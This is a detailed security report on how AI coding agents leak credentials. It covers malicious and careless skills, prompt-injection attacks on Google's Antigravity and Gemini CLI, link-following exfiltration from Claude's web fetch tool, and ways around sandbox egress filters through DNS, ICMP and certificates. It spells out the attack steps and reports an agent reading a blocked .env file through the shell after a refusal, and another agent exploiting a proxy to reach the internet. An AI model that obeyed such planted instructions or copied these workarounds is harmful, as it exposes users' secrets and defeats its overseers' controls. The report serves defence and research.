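A skill can have several faults, and Chen and colleagues counted 1,708 issues in the 520 skills. They sorted the issues into ten patterns:

| Kind of skill | Pattern | What happens | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Information exposure | A script prints or logs a credential, or returns it in a response | 1,007 |
| Vulnerable | Hardcoded credentials | The author leaves a key in the code, documentation or settings | 249 |
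| Vulnerable | Insecure storage | A script puts a credential in a command-line argument or a web address | 110 |
| Vulnerable | Artifact leakage | A credential stays behind in a temporary file, a cache or the shell history | 5 |
| Malicious | Remote exploitation | The skill gives an attacker control of the computer | 176 |
| Malicious | Defence evasion | The skill disguises its code, for example by encoding it | 116 |
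| Malicious | Credential compromise | The skill steals keys or tricks the user into supplying them | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | The skill records keystrokes or sends data to the attacker | 12 |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | The skill mines cryptocurrency on the user's computer | 4 |
| Malicious | Persistence | The skill preserves the attacker's access, for example by adding a login key | 1 |

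The study's best-known figure is that debug logging accounts for 73.5% of the issues in vulnerable skills (1,007 of 1,371). The paper also describes this as a share of "all issues", but including the malicious skills would lower it to 59%. Debug logging affects 352 of the 437 vulnerable skills (80.5%), or 2.1% of the whole sample, which is the relevant figure for someone installing a skill at random.

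About 72% of the cases with hardcoded keys had signs of AI assistance in their GitHub history. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that coding assistants spread insecure habits, but it is weak evidence without a comparison to skills that have no hardcoded keys, because people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI for most of their code.

They also write that 76.3% of the cases (397 skills) can be detected only by analysing the description and the code together. Yet their description analysis flagged only 309 candidates in total, so code analysis alone must have flagged at least 88 of the 397. The descriptions helped reviewers decide whether an exposure was intended, but a script that prints a refresh token is a problem regardless of its description.

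### What "exploitable" means

Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning that a credential leaked through at least one channel while the skill ran. Appearing in the script's printed output was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how often outsiders obtained real keys. The other 54 skills had hardcoded keys that did not leak at run time. If those keys still work, they are the easiest to steal, because anyone can copy them from the public code.

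The paper's claim that these leaks occur "during normal execution" is too strong. Only 283 of the 520 skills leaked in two or more of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one, and reviewers classed them as vulnerable because they leaked under planted instructions. In some of these cases, Claude Code may have obeyed the planted instructions and read a mock key from its own environment, which is hardly a flaw in the skill. Running the same instructions without the skill would help separate these cases from leaks caused by the skill.

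Li and colleagues searched all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for printed credentials and found a much lower leak rate than the 2.1% on SkillsMP. Their software flagged 2,511 skills, 433 of which had signs of a credential near the line that printed. They read the code of all 433 and found that only 22 printed a real secret. The rest printed things like a credential's name or a masked preview. From a sample of the other flagged skills, they estimated that about 125 more printed real secrets, which brings the total to about 0.3% of the marketplace. The upper end of their margin of error is about 0.6%.

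Differences in method explain some of this gap. Running a skill reveals secrets that appear only at run time, which reading the code can miss, but it may also attribute the agent's behaviour to the skill. The marketplaces differ too, and fewer than half of ClawHub's skills contain any code. The true rate of careless printing probably lies between the two estimates.

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) gives a much higher rate, 7.1% of the 3,984 skills then on ClawHub, but it counts a different fault. In these skills, the instructions in SKILL.md have the agent handle secrets in plain text. One email skill instructs the agent to show the user an inbox address that contains the API key, and a shopping skill instructs it to put card numbers into shell commands. Snyk sells agent security and relied on its own scanner, but its examples are convincing. Filtering a script's output wouldn't prevent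 the card leak, because the number enters the context in the user's message.

### Filtering the output

Both academic teams recommend that harnesses remove secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. Claude Code users can already do this with a hook that replaces the output, but the hook has some gaps, according to Anthropic's documentation. Telemetry, which records the agent's activity, still captures the original text. If the hook returns a replacement in the wrong format for a built-in tool, Claude Code ignores it and gives the model the original. The hook also runs only when a tool succeeds. Failed calls trigger a different hook, which the documentation describes as a way to add context rather than replace the error. A wrapper that cleans a command's output before Claude Code receives it would cover both successful and failed calls.

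The filter also needs a way to identify secrets. If it searches for the exact values of the user's keys, it misses a token that Google issued a moment ago. It can also search for common formats, such as the prefix of an AWS key, but most passwords have no recognisable format.

Suppose the secret is "demo-key-123". One filter looks for exactly that text, and another also looks for its Base64 form, a standard encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols and that anyone can reverse. Changing the key's text in some other way defeats both filters.

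| What the command prints | Exact filter | Exact and Base64 filter |
|---|---|---|
| demo-key-123 | Removes it | Removes it |
| ZGVtby1rZXktMTIz (the key in Base64) | Misses it | Removes it |
| YTpkZW1vLWtleS0xMjM= (the username "a", a colon and the key, in Base64) | Misses it | Misses it |
| WkdWdGJ5MXJaWGt0TVRJeg== (the key encoded twice) | Misses it | Misses it |
| "demo-" on one line and "key-123" on the next | Misses it | Misses it |

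The case in the third row can happen by accident, because programs often encode a username and password together when they log in to a web service. Base64 encodes three characters at a time, so text before the key can change how the key is encoded.

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds, has the same problem. Its filter checks for exact values and for common encodings such as Base64, according to GitHub's security guide. In March 2025, attackers altered a popular add-on, tj-actions/changed-files, so that it wrote secrets into build logs. CISA (2025) warned affected projects that the secrets might appear encoded twice in Base64. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets*, the attackers used double encoding to stop security tools from recognising and removing the secrets.

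Ordinary programs can also split a secret. GitHub's *Secrets reference* advises against storing structured data, such as a list of named passwords, as a single secret. According to Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, if a build extracts one password from the list, the filter no longer detects it.

Filtering is still a good remedy for the most common fault the study found, because a developer who forgets to delete a print statement isn't trying to disguise the key. It does little against a malicious skill, which can send the key over the network without printing it, or against planted instructions that tell the agent to encode a key before printing it.

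The model is not a dependable safeguard for secrets that reach it. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether phishing messages could make agents disclose credentials, and every model did so at least sometimes. When the user had asked the agent to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of cases. Without such a request, it leaked them in only 1.8% of cases but wrongly refused 88.3% of legitimate ones.

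### Separating the model from the scripts

Chen and colleagues also want frameworks to give the model and the skill's code separate memory and network access. An agent following planted instructions could no longer read a key directly from the script's environment, but it could still read whatever the script printed, because the script has to return something. The separation would help more if the harness passed on only the information the task needs. The Google Workspace script, for instance, could store the tokens out of the model's reach and report only that the login succeeded.

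Removing network access is simpler but rules out many useful skills, because a skill that needs an API key usually needs to contact the service that issued it. Anthropic runs skills without a network when developers use them through its API, while skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the computer. Li and colleagues found that 46% of 264 skills with exploitable code flaws read a secret and used the network in the same code. Splitting those jobs into separate programs would mean rewriting many skills. A later section covers designs that keep keys outside the sandbox, some of which also mask secrets in a service's replies.

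### Scanning before publication

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers scan every skill for secrets before publishing it. This works well for hardcoded keys with a standard format. Printed secrets are harder to detect, because a scanner has to work out what a variable will contain when the program runs. On ClawHub, reviewers would have to check about 20 skills with signs of a printed credential to find each real leak. Li and colleagues also tried a language model as the reviewer. Between 81% and 89% of the cases it reported were real, but it missed five or six of the 22 leaks.

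Broader security scanners often flag different listings as dangerous. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, compared three of them on 61,990 listings. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things, but a marketplace that blocked everything any of them flagged would lose 39% of its listings.

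Many of the false alarms probably come from the same ambiguity that Chen's reviewers faced with the 907 benign skills. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for researchers, reports that its scanner repeatedly flagged skills that read their own API key and called their own service.

A better check for printed secrets is to run the skill with a dummy key and search the output for that key. Doing this for a whole marketplace would be expensive, which is why Chen and colleagues tested only a tenth of SkillsMP. But a skill's author can check it in a few minutes, and should make it fail at least once to see what the error messages contain.

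### Deleting a key and rotating it

After Chen and colleagues reported the hardcoded keys, many skill authors deleted them. The paper reports removals from 107 repositories but also says that authors fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, which would be 98 of the 107 affected skills. The same keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository under other people's accounts. A fork doesn't automatically receive the original author's deletion, and GitHub warns that even rewriting the original repository's history doesn't remove a key from existing forks and downloaded copies.

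Rotating a leaked key means replacing it and revoking the old one, which otherwise keeps working. Once the service rejects the old key, any remaining copies are useless. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* therefore tells owners to revoke or rotate a leaked secret before they try to erase it.

The skill's author usually has to rotate a hardcoded key, but a printed key usually belongs to the user. It stays in that user's session history and logs even after the author removes the faulty line. Snyk found a skill that exports old session logs without removing secrets, so a key could end up in a file that someone shares much later. Users should update or remove the faulty skill before they rotate the key, because the skill may otherwise print the new key too. If the skill printed a refresh token, waiting for the access token to expire isn't enough, because the refresh token can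 be used to get another access token.

Rotating a key can't undo what someone did with it while it worked, so the owner also needs to check the account for unfamiliar activity. Rotation also doesn't help while a malicious skill is still installed, because the attacker may get the new keys too. Maintainers banned the publisher of one fake trading skill and found four remaining copies by searching for its name, but Chen and colleagues found the same hidden code under 15 different names, in 330 files across 70 repositories.

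## Google Antigravity and Gemini CLI: a secret read with one tool and sent with another

When a poorly written skill prints a key, the key reaches the model, but another tool still has to send it to an attacker. Researchers have demonstrated complete leaks of this kind in two Google products, the code editor Antigravity and the terminal agent Gemini CLI.

### Antigravity: the terminal and the browser

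In November 2025, a week after Google released Antigravity, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described how a web page could steal a developer's cloud keys. PromptArmor sells monitoring of companies' AI suppliers. Its attack works as follows:

1. A developer asks Antigravity for help with an Oracle payments feature and gives it the address of a guide found online. Halfway down the guide, in one-point type, planted text describes a tool for visualising code. To use the tool, the agent supposedly has to send it code samples and the AWS keys from the project's .env file.
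2. The agent tries to open .env with its file-reading tool, which refuses.
3. The agent prints the file with a terminal command instead, and the keys enter its context as a tool response.
4. The agent builds a web address that contains the keys and the code. The address is on webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and see every request sent to it.
5. The agent passes the address to its browser subagent, a second agent that controls a web browser. The subagent opens the page, and the keys appear in the attacker's log.

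The file-reading tool refused to open .env because the project's .gitignore file listed it. Developers use .gitignore to keep files out of a repository's history, and Antigravity by default also stopped the agent from reading those files. But that setting applied only to the file-reading tool. The terminal started an ordinary process with the developer's permissions, so the operating system let it read the file. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the model's reasoning in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. After the refusal, the model treated the security rule as a technical obstacle and reasoned that a command might work because it "operates at the shell level".

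The browser had its own rule, an allowlist of web addresses, but Google's default list included webhook.site. According to an unofficial copy of Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, the browser asks the user before it opens an unlisted address, so the developer would have seen a prompt if webhook.site had not been on the list.

Removing the entry would not have stopped every leak. PromptArmor says it found three more that didn't need the browser, which the user has to set up first. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published the same day by Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, showed two other ways to send out the contents of .env. One used a tool that fetches web pages. The other had the chat window display an image from the attacker's server, with the secret in the image's address. Rehberger had reported the same weaknesses in May 2025 to the makers of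 Windsurf, the editor on which Google based Antigravity.

### Google's response and later changes

Antigravity showed users a warning about data exfiltration when they first opened it. Google also publicly listed the problem as a known issue, which made reports of it ineligible for a bounty, and said it was working on fixes. PromptArmor therefore published without notifying Google first. That decision is debatable, because a general warning doesn't show that Google knew its default list included webhook.site.

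PromptArmor also doubted that users would catch an attack themselves. The recommended settings let the agent decide when a command needs review, and Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background.

Google has since added protections, but many of them still apply to only one tool at a time. The optional terminal sandbox on macOS blocks commands from reading files listed in the project's main .gitignore, which would stop the third step above. The user complaint *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* reports that the sandbox ignores .gitignore files in subfolders and that it blocked files the user had explicitly allowed the agent's other tools to read.

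Antigravity's command-line version is supposed to ask before reading .env. In the Google forum thread *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, xfox reported that the agent read the file without asking. Google could not reproduce this. xfox then supplied a test project with a script that loads .env itself, as many programs do. A rule on the agent's file tools wouldn't stop the agent from running such a script.

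According to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, a company's administrators can list the web addresses that the agent may open, but the list applies only to the browser agent. The page also says that terminal commands are set to "Always proceed" and the sandbox is off by default, so a company that only fills in the list has not limited what terminal commands can contact. In November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*, Antigravity began asking for approval before its browser agent downloads a file, which helps protect against malware but doesn't stop secrets from being sent out.

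The image route still worked in June 2026. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) hid instructions in a web page's title, which a reader sees only in the browser tab. The agent printed its environment variables, which protecting .env would not have prevented, and displayed an image whose address contained an API key.

Antigravity asked for approval, but the request described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination. Odson and Morris conclude that an approval prompt should show the actual command and destination, not the model's description of them. In their test, the user had told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which made the attack easier.

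### Gemini CLI: an issue sorter with a cloud login

Google uses Gemini CLI to sort the issues that people file about it. When a new issue arrives, GitHub Actions starts a temporary machine, called a runner, where the agent reads the issue and labels it.

Jobs like this combine outside text, credentials and public output because the work requires all three. The job sorts issues, which strangers write. The runner needs a token to change the issue's labels and, in Google's setup, a cloud login to reach the company's services. Open-source projects usually leave their job logs public so that contributors can see why something failed. Nobody is present to approve commands, so Google ran the agent in a mode that approved every tool call.

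*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, May 2026) reported that a single malicious issue could lead to control of the Gemini CLI repository. In automatic mode, Gemini CLI ignored the list of tools the agent was allowed to use. Google changed the program to enforce the list.

On 17 August, *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) described a second attack on the same kind of job, this time aimed at the cloud login. Lisichkin first tried to leak the login using only the two tools the agent was supposed to have, one that read files and one that printed text. In a test copy of the job, planted instructions told the agent to read the login file and print it to the log in short pieces, so that GitHub's filter for secrets wouldn't recognise it. The agent printed about 900 characters of a token of more than 3,000, then lost track. The token also expired when the job ended, which left little time to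 use it.

This failed attempt is the closer match to the Antigravity leak, because both tools were on the list and did their jobs. The attack that succeeded depended on an ordinary bug. Google's job listed the allowed tools under an old setting name that the current version of Gemini CLI no longer read. The program silently discarded the list and, with automatic approval on, allowed every tool. An error message about the unknown setting would have revealed the mistake. The attack then went as follows:

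1. The attacker files an issue with planted instructions, and the agent reads it.
2. The agent runs a command that finds the login file and sends it to the attacker's server. The command also keeps the job running for several minutes, so the login stays valid.
3. The attacker exchanges the login for access to the job's service account, the cloud identity that the agent uses.
4. That account can impersonate every other service account in the same Google Cloud project. The attacker picks one with the Editor role, which can change most of what the project contains.

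The login used Workload Identity Federation, which replaces a permanent key with temporary proof from GitHub that a particular job is running. Google recommends it because there is no permanent key to steal. But the temporary login was still stored in a file on the runner, and the designers had assumed that no attacker could run code there.

Lisichkin demonstrated the full attack in his own copy of the job, where he relaxed the agent's standing instructions so that it would reliably attempt the command. His test therefore does not show how often the real agent would have complied. A member of Google's bounty team confirmed that the real service account had the excessive permission. Google said the affected project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues, which limits what an attacker could have gained there. But the permission came from a setup script that Google gave to other organisations,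 whose projects may have held much more.

Lisichkin reported the problem on 11 June, and Google made its first fixes within a week. It corrected the restriction on tools, limited the script's permission to a single account, and added the login file to a list of files the agent can't read. If that list covers only the agent's file tools, as Antigravity's setting did, it won't stop an agent that can run arbitrary commands from reading the file. Limiting the permission is a stronger fix because it reduces what a stolen login can do. A new script doesn't withdraw permissions the old one granted, so organisations that ran the old script should check their projects.

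### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that made the first section's deployment agent vulnerable. Both Google cases have all three parts:

| | Antigravity | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | AWS keys and source code | Cloud login on the runner |
| Untrusted content | A guide found online | A public GitHub issue |
| A way to send data out | The browser subagent | The public log, or any command that used the network |

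Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, because an attacker will eventually get past a filter that works 99% of the time. This applies especially to the issue sorter, since an attacker can keep filing issues until one works. The author of a fake guide gets fewer attempts at any one developer, but may have many readers.

For the sorter, the private data is the easiest part to remove. The agent could read the issue on a machine without the cloud login and return one label from a fixed list, which a separate program would then apply. The agent would still need a way to pay for its model, and a later section covers designs that keep the keys for this out of its reach. For Antigravity, Willison suggests giving coding agents only keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker could still steal those keys and the source code, but could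 do less with the keys.

The trifecta test has two limitations. People can easily overlook a way to send data out, such as a tool that only prints text but writes it to a public log. The test also covers only theft, and an agent with permission to change a repository can damage it on a stranger's instructions without sending anything out.

### Anthropic's rule for web addresses

Willison thinks the way to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. Anthropic tried to remove most of it from Claude's web-fetch tool while still letting Claude read web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that came from the user or from an earlier search or fetch. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so planted instructions can't make the model bypass it. The rule would have stopped the last step of the Antigravity attack, because the agent built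 the address for that step itself.

The version for developers is looser because it also lets Claude fetch addresses that appear in the results of tools the developer runs. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that many applications put strangers' text into those results, or into the user's message. If one of those tools is a shell, the agent could presumably make an address fetchable by printing it first. Anthropic blocks this for its own code-execution tools but not for the developer's.

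In July 2026, Ayush Paul published an attack that leaked data despite the rule, without Claude making up any addresses. Willison (2026) explains that the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that claimed to need the user's name before it would let an AI assistant in. The site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to another page of links. Claude spelled out the name by following the links, and the site's owner could read the letters in the server log.

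The private data in this case was Claude's memories of past conversations, not credentials. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb notes that the tool could only request pages and could not submit data, yet each request revealed something.

A choice among n links conveys up to log₂ n bits, so k choices convey up to k × log₂ n. With 26 links, one for each letter, each choice conveys about 4.7 bits. A 40-character key with 64 possibilities for each character contains 240 bits, so 40 choices among 64 links would be enough to leak it. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of fetches, but even five fetches from pages with 1,000 links each can convey about 50 bits, enough for a ten-letter name.

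Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. Claude can no longer follow links from one chapter of a manual to the next unless the user supplies the next chapter's address or a search returns it. This makes the tool less useful, but the loss is small compared with removing it.

### Canaries, activations and a leakage budget

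When an agent needs all three parts of the trifecta, the remaining option is to detect a theft in progress. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested a prototype with three monitors.

The first monitor examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It reads them at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so encoding the secret in the output can't hide it. For each of several late layers of the model, it measures how far the activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts:

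distance = √ Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001)

Here zᵢ is one activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance on the harmless prompts. A small neural network uses the distances to decide whether the input is an attack. On Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model, the monitor scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means it separates attacks from harmless prompts perfectly and 0.5 is chance. The best text-based detector scored 0.90.

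The second monitor uses canary credentials, which are fake keys planted in the model's context. No legitimate task uses them, so a canary in the output is strong evidence of a leak. If the context contains m real keys and k canaries, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked canary. With one real key, four canaries and β = 0.01, that is about 79%. Chauhan and Revankar warn that the advantage can disappear if the attacker can tell which key is real. PromptArmor's planted text asked for the AWS keys specifically, so a canary stored under another name would probably have remained untouched.

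The third monitor estimates how much each reply reveals about the secret and adds up the estimates over the conversation. It intervenes as the total approaches a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. It is meant to catch slow leaks like the one in Paul's attack. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little of a secret. The monitor caught 90% of the conversations with no false blocks, while LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12%. The conversations the monitor missed had most of their attacks near the beginning and ended before the total reached the threshold.

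They also tested combinations on single-turn attacks from public benchmarks, and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Defence | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for canaries in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Canary search and a filter on incoming text | 82% | 15% |
| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

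The full prototype still missed 6% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. A false-alarm rate of 1.8% would mean about nine interruptions in 500 harmless prompts, which is tolerable if an alarm only pauses the agent for review.

Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary. The activation monitor requires access to the model's internals, so only the makers of most commercial models could use it on them. Chauhan and Revankar did not test whether a monitor trained on one model works on another, and they wrote the multi-turn conversations themselves. The leakage estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new session. They want independent replication of the near-perfect activation score.

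The prototype's most important limitation for coding agents is that it doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a "severe structural blind spot". In the Antigravity attack, the agent put the keys in the address it gave to the browser. In the Gemini CLI attack, a shell command sent the login file directly, so the secret didn't have to appear in the model's text. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking arguments before a tool runs. This could have caught a canary in the browser's address, but not one in the login file, because the command named the file without showing its contents.

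## Bedrock, Vercel and Docker: data leaving through filtered networks

A command can send out a secret that the model never sees, as in the Gemini CLI attack. Egress control can still stop it because it acts on the network traffic itself. In 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed ways around egress control in Amazon Bedrock, Docker Sandboxes and Vercel Sandbox, which all run agents' code in microVMs. In each case, the data got out even though the virtual machine worked as designed.

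### What a filter can read

A program that fetches a web page first asks a DNS server for the site's numeric address. It then connects to that address and starts TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. As TLS starts, the program announces the site's name in an unencrypted field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Only then does it send the request itself, in encrypted form. A filter can act at any of these points:

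| What the filter reads | What a rule can decide | How code can get around the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The DNS lookup | Whether to look up this name | Connect to a numeric address without a lookup |
| The numeric address | Whether to allow this address | Use another site at the same address |
| The name in the SNI field | Whether to allow this hostname | Announce an approved name, then request a different site |
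| The decrypted request | Whether to allow this site, path, method and account | Hide the secret in a request that the rules allow |

Vercel filters mainly on the SNI field, a choice cramforce explained on the company's behalf on X. Rules based only on DNS lookups or IP addresses fail for the reasons in the table. A web proxy handles only web traffic, and programs have to be set up to use it. SNI filtering works on TLS connections, which now carry almost all traffic, including that of many databases.

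The trick in the table's third row, domain fronting, works when one company's servers host both sites and accept the mismatch between the two names. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's filter doesn't prevent them by default, because it normally passes approved connections on without decrypting them. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own sandbox software.

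A filter also has to cover lookups, because a lookup can carry data even if no connection follows.

### Bedrock: a secret inside a domain name

Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes a code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network. AWS originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

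The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up any domain name. An attacker could use this as follows:

1. The attacker registers a domain and runs its name server, the machine that answers lookups for every name ending in that domain.
2. Planted instructions, for example in a spreadsheet, lead the agent to run code that reads a secret and adds it to the front of the attacker's domain.
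3. The code looks up the resulting name. AWS's DNS server has no answer stored, so it passes the question on to the attacker's name server.
4. The attacker reads the secret in that server's log.

The attacker can also send commands back, disguised as the numeric addresses that a lookup returns. BeyondTrust used this to control the interpreter interactively.

How much an attacker could steal depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust notes that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and every password and key in its secrets manager. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, independently found the same DNS leak and warns that people who trust the word "sandbox" often grant permissions they would never give an interpreter with internet access.

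BeyondTrust reported the leak on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon rolled it back, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. It rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April.

AWS had defended the behaviour by saying that Sandbox mode needs DNS to reach S3, but that only requires looking up Amazon's own names. Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) tested Sandbox mode on 26 April and found that Amazon's names still resolved while outside names failed, so AWS could evidently block outside names without blocking its own.

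AWS had advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, but Gebala found that it had the same leak. In a private network with no route to the internet, Gebala's interpreter could still look up outside names because Amazon's standard DNS server answers those lookups. A customer who moved from Sandbox to VPC mode on AWS's advice and changed nothing else may therefore have ended up with weaker protection against this attack than before. Adding Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters lookups, stopped the leak in Gebala's test. The basic version is cheap, at $0.60 per million lookups.

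### Why a volume limit doesn't protect a key

Lampson's fallback for covert channels was to accept some leakage and limit how much data the channels can carry. This limit helps protect large files. BeyondTrust's demonstration sent at most 60 characters of Base64 text, or 45 bytes, per lookup. At that rate, a one-megabyte file needs about 22,000 lookups, and a monitor has a good chance of noticing them.

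An API key is much smaller. Each dot-separated label in a domain name can hold up to 63 characters, so a 40-character key fits in one label. DNS treats uppercase and lowercase letters as equivalent, which could garble a key that uses both, but re-encoding the key in an alphabet of 32 safe characters solves this. Each character then carries five bits, so the 240-bit key from the previous section's example takes up 240 / 5 = 48 characters and still fits.

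One lookup is therefore enough to steal a key, and a limit of one lookup an hour would only delay the theft of a second. Unit 42's demonstration used a single lookup to send out a short test secret. AWS sells more advanced firewall rules that look for data hidden in DNS traffic, at $0.16 an hour for each private network, or about $117 a month. These rules are probably better at spotting a long transfer than one odd-looking name, whereas an allowlist of names doesn't depend on detection.

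### Docker: lookups, and a rule that didn't survive a restart

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs, usually on a developer's own computer. According to Docker's *Network policies*, which describes an early version, all agent traffic had to pass through a filtering proxy or stay inside the sandbox. However, OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that the allowlist covered only web traffic. The sandbox's DNS server forwarded every lookup to the host without checking the list, so the Bedrock attack would have worked here too.

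The other flaw involved ICMP, the protocol used by the "ping" command, whose messages can carry arbitrary data. Docker blocked ICMP when it created a sandbox's network. But when Docker's background service restarted, it rebuilt the network from saved settings without the block, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026). Someone testing a new sandbox would have found the block in place, so network tests should include a restart.

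Both flaws scored 5.7 out of 10, and version 0.33.0 fixed both. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the current design, in which the DNS server enforces the network policy and a proxy on the host checks all TCP connections, the kind that web pages and most databases use. Docker blocks ICMP, and UDP is off by default. Version 0.55.0, released on 30 November, is the better choice for anyone updating now. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that this version fixed a flaw in how Docker handles keys, which was introduced in version 0.43.0 and is covered in the next section.

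Other products also open DNS to make domain rules work. According to E2B's *internet access*, when a rule in the E2B sandbox service names a domain, the service automatically allows traffic to the public DNS server 8.8.8.8 unless the user turns this off. That server will also look up an attacker's domain.

### Vercel: an approved server as courier

Vercel's filter checks DNS lookups against the same list of domains as connections, so a simple DNS leak fails under a policy that lists only domains. On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR published a way around the filter that uses an approved server, described in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). The agent connects to the approved server and presents a specially made digital certificate, a file that normally proves identity. While handling the certificate, the approved server sends a request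 carrying the data to the attacker's server.

This fits a standard feature of certificates, which can contain web addresses where the recipient may fetch related information, such as whether the issuer has cancelled the certificate. An agent that writes its own certificate could put a secret in such an address. The filter would check the SNI field and find only an approved name. The approved server, which is outside Vercel's control, would then send the request to the attacker.

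The attack needs an approved server that accepts certificates from its clients and follows the addresses in them. Many servers never request client certificates, so the risk depends on which domains a customer has approved. AIR sells AI security and has reason to stress the danger, but its co-founder told Smalley that the company had found no evidence of real attacks.

As of 13 October, Vercel had no fix. AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. That is plausible, since the faulty behaviour is in other companies' servers. From 18 August to 1 September, Vercel (2026) had offered up to $50,000 per report for ways out of its sandbox, including ways past the filter. AIR published its finding six weeks after the programme closed.

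Customers can also open the DNS route themselves. Vercel's default policy allows all traffic. A policy that lists IP ranges but no domains leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, even if every range is private. A customer could reasonably believe that such a policy keeps all data inside the company.

### When the approved domain is the way out

Developers tend to approve domains the agent needs for downloads, but many of those sites also accept uploads. GitLab's documentation page *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a list of recommended domains for its agents. The list includes gist.github.com, where anyone with an account can publish text. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that someone could use these domains to take data out.

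The attacker may not need the victim's account. Planted instructions can include a key to the attacker's own account on the approved service, which the agent then uses to upload the secret there. A domain rule can't distinguish this upload from ordinary use because both go to the same domain.

Storage services have the same problem because customers share their domains. In Gebala's April test, Bedrock's Sandbox mode could still connect to S3, where anyone can rent storage. Gebala suggests that an agent could copy data into an attacker's S3 storage, but he did not test this from start to finish. He recommends restricting the interpreter's permissions. This limits what the agent can read, but it may not stop the upload if the planted code includes a URL that already grants permission to write to the attacker's storage.

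Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, demonstrated this kind of leak. Its attack code ran inside a sandbox and tried combinations of domain and program until the rules allowed one. It then used that combination to send data out every few minutes.

An approved service can also have flaws. In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI test could reach a package proxy, a service that downloads software for machines without internet access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that the agent found a flaw that made the proxy fetch any address the agent requested, which gave it the proxy's internet access. GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's own connections to the package sites it serves, which would have made the flaw of little use to the agent. A later section covers the incident.

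### What each remedy costs

Cutting off the network is the most reliable remedy. Vercel's strictest setting, which also blocks DNS, would have prevented every leak described above. But the agent then can't install a package, copy a repository or call an outside model. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, suggests opening the network while trusted setup runs and closing it before the agent's code starts. This suits a job whose needs are known in advance, such as analysing one data file, but a coding agent often discovers halfway through that it needs another library. Private data should be loaded only after the packages are installed and network access is limited to the data's source, because a malicious package could otherwise send the data out before the network closes.

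A simpler option is to let only the proxy make lookups. The code gives the proxy a name, and the proxy checks it against the allowlist before asking any DNS server, so names outside the list never leave the machine. However, programs that ignore proxy settings stop working. Docker and Vercel mostly avoid this problem by redirecting traffic automatically and checking lookups in their own DNS servers. That is easier for users but requires two components to apply the same list, which is where Docker's first flaw arose.

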